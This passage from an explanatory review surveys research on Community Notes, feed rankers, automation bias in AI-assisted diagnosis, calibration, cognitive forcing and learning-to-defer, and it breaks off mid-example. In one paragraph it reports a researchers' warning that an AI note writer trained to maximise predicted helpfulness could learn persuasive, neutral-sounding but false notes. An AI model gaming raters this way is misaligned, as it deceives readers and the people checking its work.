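A majority vote picks note 1, which has 74% support overall (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10), over note 2, which has 60%. Suppose side A has viewpoint +1, side B has viewpoint −1, and raters don't differ in generosity. For note 1, μ + i_n + f_n must equal 0.9 and μ + i_n − f_n must equal 0.1. This gives μ + i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.4, so the model attributes much of side A's support for the note to shared politics. For note 2, μ + i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0. If μ is 0.4, the note terms i_n are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 would show only note 2. Side A's larger size doesn't affect this result. The Bradley-Terry model used to train chatbots would have used only the overall 74% and 60%.

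In the real calculation, X estimates all the terms together and adds a penalty that pulls them towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings, in practice at least about ten, before its term can rise far. The crossing rule can also hide a correct note if one side dislikes its content, because the model measures agreement and does not check facts.

The evidence on published notes is encouraging. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. They also cite estimates that a note cuts a post's further spread by 46% to 62%. The bigger problem is that few notes are approved, and they often arrive after most people have seen the post. Even among human-written notes that received at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters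 approved only 10.4%.

### AI writers and human raters

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed letting AI models write notes while only humans rate them. They argued that people trust the system because of who rates the notes, rather than who writes them. The ratings could also help train the AI models. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft and estimate the note term it would receive, and the AI would learn to write notes with higher note terms.

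This trains the AI to maximize predicted helpfulness, which carries the same danger as maximizing predicted replies. Li and colleagues warn that an AI trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive and neutral-sounding but wrong, and to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that large numbers of AI notes would overwhelm the raters and discourage human writers.

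X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but the human notes often had more time to collect ratings. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

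Li and Bakker therefore looked at the 108,169 individual ratings. Politically central raters scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, more steeply on the right. In a second test, they kept only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post. The AI's average helpfulness score was still higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in the share of notes that would have appeared was too small to rule out chance. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

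By June 2026, AI writers were central to Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who run the system, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of raters' judgements. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86%. Human writers still mattered, since 30% of posts with an approved note had no AI proposal.

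The AI writer depends on people at several points. Users' requests for notes help determine which posts it receives, and past ratings train the models that write and filter its drafts. Every minute, another model checks each new note's ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X also sets an AI writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is approved notes minus rejected ones, divided by all notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

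These figures show that AI can supply more notes that people approve of while taking less of volunteers' time. They don't show whether the notes are as accurate as before, because both evaluations are based on ratings. The effect on human writers is also unclear. On 42% of posts with an approved note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but the figure would be the same if volunteers had stopped bothering to write notes.

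### An editor against an algorithm

Few studies have directly compared a human curator with an automated one on a live site. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) did so at a large German news outlet from December 2017 to May 2018. The homepage listed about 80 articles in an order chosen by an editor. Half the time, at random, visitors saw that order. Otherwise, an algorithm filled the fourth slot with the article from the editor's list that it predicted the visitor was most likely to click, leaving the first three unchanged.

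The researchers measured clicks on the fourth slot. In a raw comparison, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer than the editor. When they compared each reader's visits with that same reader's other visits, the algorithm got about 4% more. The two results differ because many people visited only once or twice, and the algorithm had little data on them. The editor did better with readers who had made up to about three visits, and the algorithm moved ahead at around five. By 50 visits it was getting 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added little.

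The editor also did better when the news was surprising, such as when German parties were forming a coalition or German athletes won Olympic gold. For six days in January 2018, a coding error cut the algorithm off from new data about its readers. Its clicks fell to about 11% below the editor's, even though it kept everything it had learned up to December.

These results suggest that an editor should serve new visitors and handle unusual days, while the algorithm serves regular readers. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary of the published version, estimates that the best combination would bring up to 13% more clicks. That would be synergy, but it is a projection, since the experiment compared only the editor with the algorithm. Claussen and colleagues also estimated that automating the whole page would bring in an extra $18,270 a month, more than the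 $7,200 cost of a data scientist. This estimate assumes that the gain in one slot would carry over to all of them, and it leaves out the editors who picked the 80 articles, whom the experiment never replaced.

The algorithm was designed to increase clicks, and it did less well on variety. Readers who saw its choices spread their clicks over fewer subjects, and this narrowing grew with repeated visits. The effect was strongest among people whose reading was already narrow. A site that wants to inform its readers would have to weigh this loss of variety against the extra clicks.

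### Engagement against stated preferences

Milli and colleagues compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranker would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

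The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets the ranker selected expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Participants liked the ranker's selections slightly more overall (0.06) but liked its political selections less (0.18). Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that this ranker kept people on the site longer.

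Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets using that person's own answers. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There may have been little civil disagreement to promote among so few tweets. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without pushing readers further towards their own side.

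### Rebuilding the feed

These experiments measured reactions to a single article or tweet. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for longer to see whether attitudes change. Several large studies with Meta tested changes such as returning to a chronological feed and found no effect on polarization. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. According to the abstract quoted by LaStoria (2026), in *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms*, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made opinions on several issues more conservative. Switching it off didn't reverse the shift in opinions, and neither change affected how people felt about the opposing party.

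A chronological feed removes the ranker without replacing it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested replacements built for a social purpose. Its 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five new rankers. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third showed posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth favoured political posts that a language model expected both parties to value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

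The main outcome was affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On a 100-point scale, the new rankers together narrowed this gap by 1.5 points, a small change but equal to about two and a half years of the average American increase. Only the ranker that also moved outrage down and the one that added news had clear effects on their own. The ranker that predicted approval from both parties, the most similar in approach to Community Notes, did not. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the gap by 2.1 points by moving polarizing posts down, so the result seems repeatable.

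The new rankers didn't clearly hurt the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. X's own ranker therefore wasn't maximizing the time users spent there, at least on desktop computers, where the extension exclusively worked. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

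### When a ranker should hold back

The German algorithm filled its slot for every visitor, including those it had no data on. It could have kept the editor's choice whenever its confidence was low. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when such a rule helps. The system acts only if its confidence reaches a threshold t, and otherwise falls back on a safe default, such as the most popular items or review by a person. This resembles deferring single decisions to a person, except that the fallback is often just another list.

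Doku proves that raising the threshold always makes the remaining recommendations more accurate if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence levels where predictions are more accurate on average than those with higher confidence. Suppose predictions with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 are right 75% of the time, but those above 0.8 are right only 70% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 then discards the more accurate predictions.

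Whether this happens depends on why the system is unsure. It may lack data, as with a new user, or the world may have changed since it gathered the data. Doku tested both cases on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by withholding the least confident predictions and measuring the typical error, in stars, of the rest:

| Predictions withheld | New users, confidence from amount of data | Later ratings, confidence from amount of data | Later ratings, confidence from agreement among models |
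|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, withholding more always helped. When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, withholding more than a tenth made results worse, because even a lot of old data is little help in telling whether tastes have changed. Comparing five separately trained models worked much better, since they tended to disagree on the hard cases.

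The German news site had both problems. Its algorithm could have used a count of past visits to identify first-time visitors and leave them to the editor. The count would not have helped on the day of a surprise in the coalition talks, because it would still have marked a reader with 500 visits as familiar. A newsroom could handle such days by letting an editor switch off personalization.

Holding back also has a drawback, since a ranker that usually falls back on the default saves its owner little work. Using an online shop's data, Doku compared two ways to identify visitors likely to buy. Both separated likely buyers from the rest about equally well, but a rule based on the length of the visit gave confident predictions for only 30% of visits, while a trained model gave them for about 80%.

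### Whose preferences count

An obvious objection to asking people what they want is that they don't act on their answers. Someone may ask for foreign news and then read about football every evening, and a ranker that relied on their survey answer would serve them badly. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users, who have the most experience of both, preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

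The objection is reasonable for football but weaker for politics, where participants in Milli and colleagues' study didn't want more of what the engagement ranker chose. A furious reply is poor evidence that someone was glad to see the post. But stated preferences aren't neutral either, since they favoured the reader's own side. Some researchers have begun to develop a sensible compromise, which is to use survey answers to learn which kinds of engagement people later endorse, and to give weight only to those. The ranker can still learn from millions of clicks, which is more data than any survey could collect.

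The other objection is that editors and designers impose their own values. They do, but so does anyone who sets a ranking formula, for example by counting a reply as five likes. At the German site, editors followed the click figures closely and tended to give the homepage to subjects that drew readers, so their values may have differed less from those built into the algorithm than their role suggests. The objection is harder to answer for Stray and colleagues' rankers, because researchers chose the aims, participants didn't know which ranker they had, and participants enjoyed some of the feeds that made them less hostile less than their usual ones. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. The objection is easier to answer for Community Notes than for most systems, because X publishes the algorithm and the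 ratings, so outsiders can check how a note won approval.

Letting users choose their own ranker would avoid some of this, but their choices depend partly on the rankers they have already used. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed.

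## When the AI advises and a person decides

In AI advice, the AI suggests an answer for one case at a time and a person decides, whereas a recommender orders thousands of items and nobody approves the list. With AI advice, the person is in the loop in the strict sense, but the AI may still make the decision in practice if she follows its suggestion without thinking.

### One decision, step by step

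Suppose a family doctor sees a woman who may have a urinary tract infection. The doctor considers the case, including details the software has no record of, such as how ill the patient looks. The doctor may first estimate the chance of infection, say at 60%, or go straight to the software. The doctor then sees the software's advice, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and accepts or overrides it. A few days later, a laboratory culture may show whether the patient had an infection. This is called outcome feedback, and many decisions made with AI advice lack it.

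Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It arises when a doctor reads the advice, as when she sees "infection likely" and doesn't ask the question that would have ruled infection out. When she then decides, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor who checks carefully can still accept wrong advice if it is plausible.

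The two mistakes trade off against each other. Let A be the share of cases in which the advice is right, p the share of those that the doctor also gets right, and q the share she gets right when the advice is wrong. Her accuracy with advice is then:

T = A × p + (1 − A) × q

A doctor who always follows the AI's advice is exactly as accurate as the AI. Suppose the AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. A second doctor wrongly overrides 45 of those 900 correct answers and fixes 40 of the AI's 100 errors. She ends with 895 right answers, five fewer than the AI alone, even though she fixed 40% of its errors and rejected only 5% of its correct advice. As the AI becomes more accurate, a doctor has to be more selective about overriding it if she is to improve on its results.

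### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested over-reliance in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the participants, the advice was error-free. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the advice.

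Reviewers who didn't know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial didn't measure how the physicians would have done alone. It also doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that all the physicians had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

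A more basic objection is that the trial may only show the effect of wrong information in general, since a mistaken colleague might have done the same damage. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports this objection. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The objection is right that the trial doesn't demonstrate automation bias, which would require showing that physicians checked less because a machine was advising them. But hospitals still have reason to worry, since software that advises on every patient can repeat the same error far more often than a colleague can.

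Earlier evidence came from mammography. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists assigned the correct category on a standard scale of suspicion in these shares of cases:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
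|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the researchers had invented the suggestions, with an error rate of 12 in 40, far above that of software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment showed that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss as a result.

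An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports on an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without help. They apparently took the absence of a prompt as advice that there was no cancer.

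### Ignoring right advice

Physicians can also go wrong by changing their judgments too little in response to the AI's advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that detects a dangerously narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. Five American cardiologists each read 200 scans with and without the software, taking a four-week break between sessions. The software flagged all 100 scans that showed severe narrowing.

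The cardiologists caught 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it. The main measure, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.865 to 0.883. Neither improvement was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Most of the errors were in patients whose valve is narrow but whose blood pressure readings across it look only moderately abnormal. Help was most needed with these patients, but the share of severe cases caught among them rose only from 66.4% to 71.7%.

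The cardiologists had some reason for caution. Copying the software every time would have caught every severe case, but it would also have raised false alarms on 18 of the 50 scans with moderate narrowing. None of the five consistently accepted its advice, and the accuracy of those who accepted more of it generally improved more. One senior cardiologist hardly changed. Playford and colleagues found a significant improvement among the other four, but they chose to leave out that reader after seeing the results, so this is only a hint. The software cut the average reading time from about 6 minutes to 4.5. Its maker sponsored the study, which makes the disappointing main result more believable than a favourable one would have been.

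It is hard to tell from this study whether the cardiologists distrusted AI or would have resisted any new source of advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) separated these two explanations in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked for a diagnosis and treatment before and after showing them a further piece of evidence. Some physicians read that this evidence was an AI prediction, and others that it came from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they use every week. The stated accuracy was the same for both.

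The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when the information was labeled as AI. For example, if a dipstick result moved a physician from thinking an infection 50% likely to 70%, an equally accurate AI prediction would move her only to about 62%. Roughly a third largely ignored the AI. According to records, these physicians used less technology at their clinics but treated patients and prescribed much as the others did, so they weren't simply worse doctors.

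The experiment measures how differently physicians respond to the AI and dipstick labels, not how far either response is from ideal. If physicians trust dipsticks too much, some of their caution about AI could be healthy. But physicians who used the AI also misread it. They treated positive and negative predictions as equally informative, which they were not, and when they saw the AI's prediction alongside a signal that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues attribute an increase in antibiotic prescribing to these mistakes. Persuading physicians to trust AI more would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, and might have led to even more needless antibiotics.

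### What a confidence score leaves out

An obvious remedy for both mistakes is to show a score for how sure the AI is, so that the doctor can rely on confident advice and question the rest. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two sets of user studies in which it didn't help to calibrate such scores, so that, for example, 60% of patients with a score of 60% have an infection. In one set, people did better with scores skewed towards over- or under-confidence. In the other, scores were useful, but calibrated ones were no more useful than uncalibrated ones.

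Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that perfectly calibrated scores can fail a sensible person who knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the software relies on a blood marker that a common drug also raises. The doctor knows who takes the drug, and the software doesn't. The numbers with an infection might be:

| Software's score | Doctor doubtful | Doctor confident | All patients |
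|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 100 |
| 60% | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 100 |

The last column shows that the scores are perfectly calibrated. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because patients she feels confident about are infected more often. But among the patients she is doubtful about, those with a score of 60% are less likely to be infected than those with a score of 40%, since her doubt usually comes from knowing that the drug explains the marker. If treatment is worthwhile above a 35% chance of infection, she should treat her doubtful patients at a score of 40% and not at 60%, a rule she will not find if she becomes more willing to treat as the score rises.

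The solution is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. A doubtful doctor would then see 30% where the original software showed 60%, and a confident one would see 90%. A higher score would again always mean a higher chance. The doctor must therefore state her own confidence before the software can show her a number.

The same researchers tested the idea on people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In an online game with 703 participants, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers skewed which cards players saw so that players' hunches fitted the AI's scores well or badly. When their first guess was poor, players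 in the groups with a good fit ended up with the best available guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

The rigging also changed how misleading the cards were, so some of that gap may come from the evidence rather than the fit. A fourth group allowed a cleaner comparison because its cards were rigged in the same way as the worst-fitting group's, but the scores were recalibrated to players' confidence. Its players chose the best guess only about 2 points more often. The theory explains why calibration alone can disappoint, but the correction has so far brought only a small gain. It may help more when people play for longer, since *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a perfect fit lets people learn more efficiently how best to use the AI.

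### When explanations help

An explanation such as "infection likely because the marker is high" could help a doctor spot the problem with the blood marker and discount the advice. But explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a page of argument for a rare diagnosis may take as much thought as making the diagnosis.

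The form of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

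| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

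The researchers credit the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to judge the advice. The figures support this explanation when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with either one. Some of the advantage came from GPT-4 giving more accurate advice when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. However, that comparison drops the cases where the formats differed most, and a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning probably helps, but mainly by making people more willing to accept good advice.

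### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing tries to make people think for themselves when an AI advises them. A doctor might have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or write down why its suggestion could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In earlier experiments with AI advice, forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people found the most effective versions the most frustrating, which is an obstacle in a clinic where staff can click past a prompt.

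Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect. They failed especially with the people one would most want to reach, those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis first with physicians who answered first and then gave their answers to the AI. Seventy American physicians, 27 in the first group and 43 in the second, diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. In both groups, the AI then produced a table of agreements and disagreements with a critique of each diagnosis, which the physician could discuss with it before giving a final answer.

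The group that answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The group that saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. Physicians who had answered first improved these parts in 36% of cases after consulting the AI and made them worse in 8%.

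An unexpected flaw in the trial weakens this evidence against cognitive forcing. When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers before giving its analysis and tended to agree with them, so they didn't get the independent second opinion they were supposed to get. In a sample of cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the physician's. The AI was also right most of the time, so the trial provides little evidence about whether committing to an answer first protects people when the AI is wrong.

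### A second opinion on the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial resembled their earlier one, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases and errors planted in the advice for three of them, but the advice now came from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received the flawed advice, and one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of judgements by three AI models from different families.

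Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is about half the 14-point gap in the first trial, although the comparison is rough because the participants were different and the model was newer. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them worked. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it shows the physician which answers to doubt, while a general accuracy figure applies equally to all six.

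If so, the nudge may have worked more by giving physicians better advice than by making them think. A physician who rejects ChatGPT's answer because three other models gave it a red light is still relying on AI. That reliance is useful as long as the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They may catch errors that researchers plant more easily than errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models trained on similar text can go wrong in similar ways.

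An AI's general accuracy figure might be more useful if it were presented as a warning about error. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on medical decisions and found that warning people about an AI's risk of error protected them from its biases better than stating its accuracy did. "Wrong one time in ten" gives the same information as "90% accurate" but also reminds the reader to look for mistakes.

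### Learning from outcomes

All of these remedies act before the decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have neglected learning after it. They re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found no synergy on average, and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

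Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on one scale:

g = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) / typical spread of scores

Zero means that the team only matched its better member. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.31 means that the team scored about 3 points lower. The 74 studies supplied 370 such comparisons:

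| Condition | Comparisons | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In the last two rows, explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, while the estimate for explanations with feedback was positive. The difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

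A plausible reason for this pattern is that a doctor who only learns whether the AI was right can work out how often to trust it, but not in which cases. If she also sees the AI's reasons, she may notice after twenty patients that advice based on a blood marker is repeatedly wrong for patients on a certain drug. Without feedback, she can judge those reasons only by how convincing they sound.

But the positive estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability given the data and the model's assumptions, runs from a modest loss to a sizeable gain. The interval is wide because there were only 24 comparisons, from just four studies. Comparisons within a study share much of their design, and often the same task and AI, so these 24 provide much less information than 24 separate experiments would. There is considerably stronger evidence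 that explanations are associated with negative synergy when there is no feedback.

The finding is also correlational. None of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the analysis compares studies that may differ in many other ways. Researchers who provide feedback might also choose easier tasks, pay participants for accuracy or use an AI whose mistakes are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis, adding each of the original meta-analysis's other explanatory factors in turn, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. This makes some other explanations less likely, but factors that nobody recorded could still explain the finding.

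The true effect of learning could also be larger than the estimate, because most studies reported one average over all cases, which combines participants' weaker early attempts with their later ones. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants gradually came to side with the AI where it was better, but only if the task gave them a usable sign of where that was. Hullman, Kale and Hartline go further and argue that researchers blamed participants for bias in many experiments on AI advice where even an ideal reasoner couldn't have identified the right answer from what participants saw.

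An experiment that assigns feedback at random would settle much of this and would be cheap to run. Using the result in a hospital would be harder. The family doctor can get a culture result within days. A radiologist learns fairly soon whether a woman she recalled had cancer, but if she sent the woman home, a missed cancer may take years to appear. She therefore learns more about false alarms than about the cancers she and the AI both missed. Practice on old scans with known outcomes would show her both kinds of error right away. But all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments, so nobody knows how well such lessons would carry over to the clinic.

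## Dividing cases between the AI and people

When an AI only gives advice, a person still decides every case. This takes up her time, and both her mistakes and the AI's can affect the decisions. With deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of online content moderation, where software removes posts that plainly break the rules and people judge the ambiguous ones, using their knowledge of the culture. A component called the router, or the rejector in many papers, chooses who decides each case.

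### When to defer

The router estimates how likely the AI and the person are to be right about the case at hand. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule that produces the fewest is:

defer if P(person is right | x) > max P(y | x)

Here x is everything the system can observe about the case, and y is a possible answer. The right-hand side is the probability the AI gives to the answer it rates most likely. Suppose software gives a patient a 60% chance of having an infection. The right-hand side is then 60%, so the software should defer to a doctor who is right for 80% of such patients, but not to one who is right for 55%. The doctor's overall record doesn't matter, so even if she is worse than the software on most patients, she should get the ones she judges more accurately than it does.

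This rule treats the doctor's time as free. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, which sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost, counting both mistakes and fees. If a mistake costs 100 and the doctor's time costs 30, keeping the patient above costs 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, while deferring costs 0.2 × 100 + 30 = 50. The software should keep the case, even though the doctor is more likely to be right. The paper also lets the router choose what extra information to buy for the expert. An expert who does worse unaided can become the best choice if a document or test would help her enough to cover its price.

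### How a router learns

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn them from past cases. Each record needs the details of the case, the right answer and the person's answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a standard method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. A model gives a score to each possible answer and to one extra option, "defer", with all the scores adding up to 1. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

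loss = −log s(right answer) − [person was right] × log s(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Each past case therefore raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person was right.

Suppose 60 of 100 similar patients had an infection, and the doctor was right about 80 of the 100. Training pushes up "infection" 60 times, "no infection" 40 times and "defer" 80 times. The loss is lowest when each score equals its share of these 180 pushes, which gives 60/180, 40/180 and 80/180. "Defer" has the highest score, so the system defers. This is the same comparison as in the optimal rule, 80% against 60%, but the model learned it without anyone estimating the two probabilities separately.

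The method requires people to answer many past cases, including ones that the AI will later handle alone. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed when there are several experts. For each past case, its method picks one expert at random and is more likely to request an answer if the routers still under consideration disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% as many requests.

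A simpler router uses only the AI's confidence and sends a case to a person when that confidence falls below a cut-off. It needs no model of the person, but it works only if people do better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. For example, a blurred scan may be equally hard for both.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 unusual:

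| | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 760 (95%) | 704 (88%) |
| Unusual | 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 864 |

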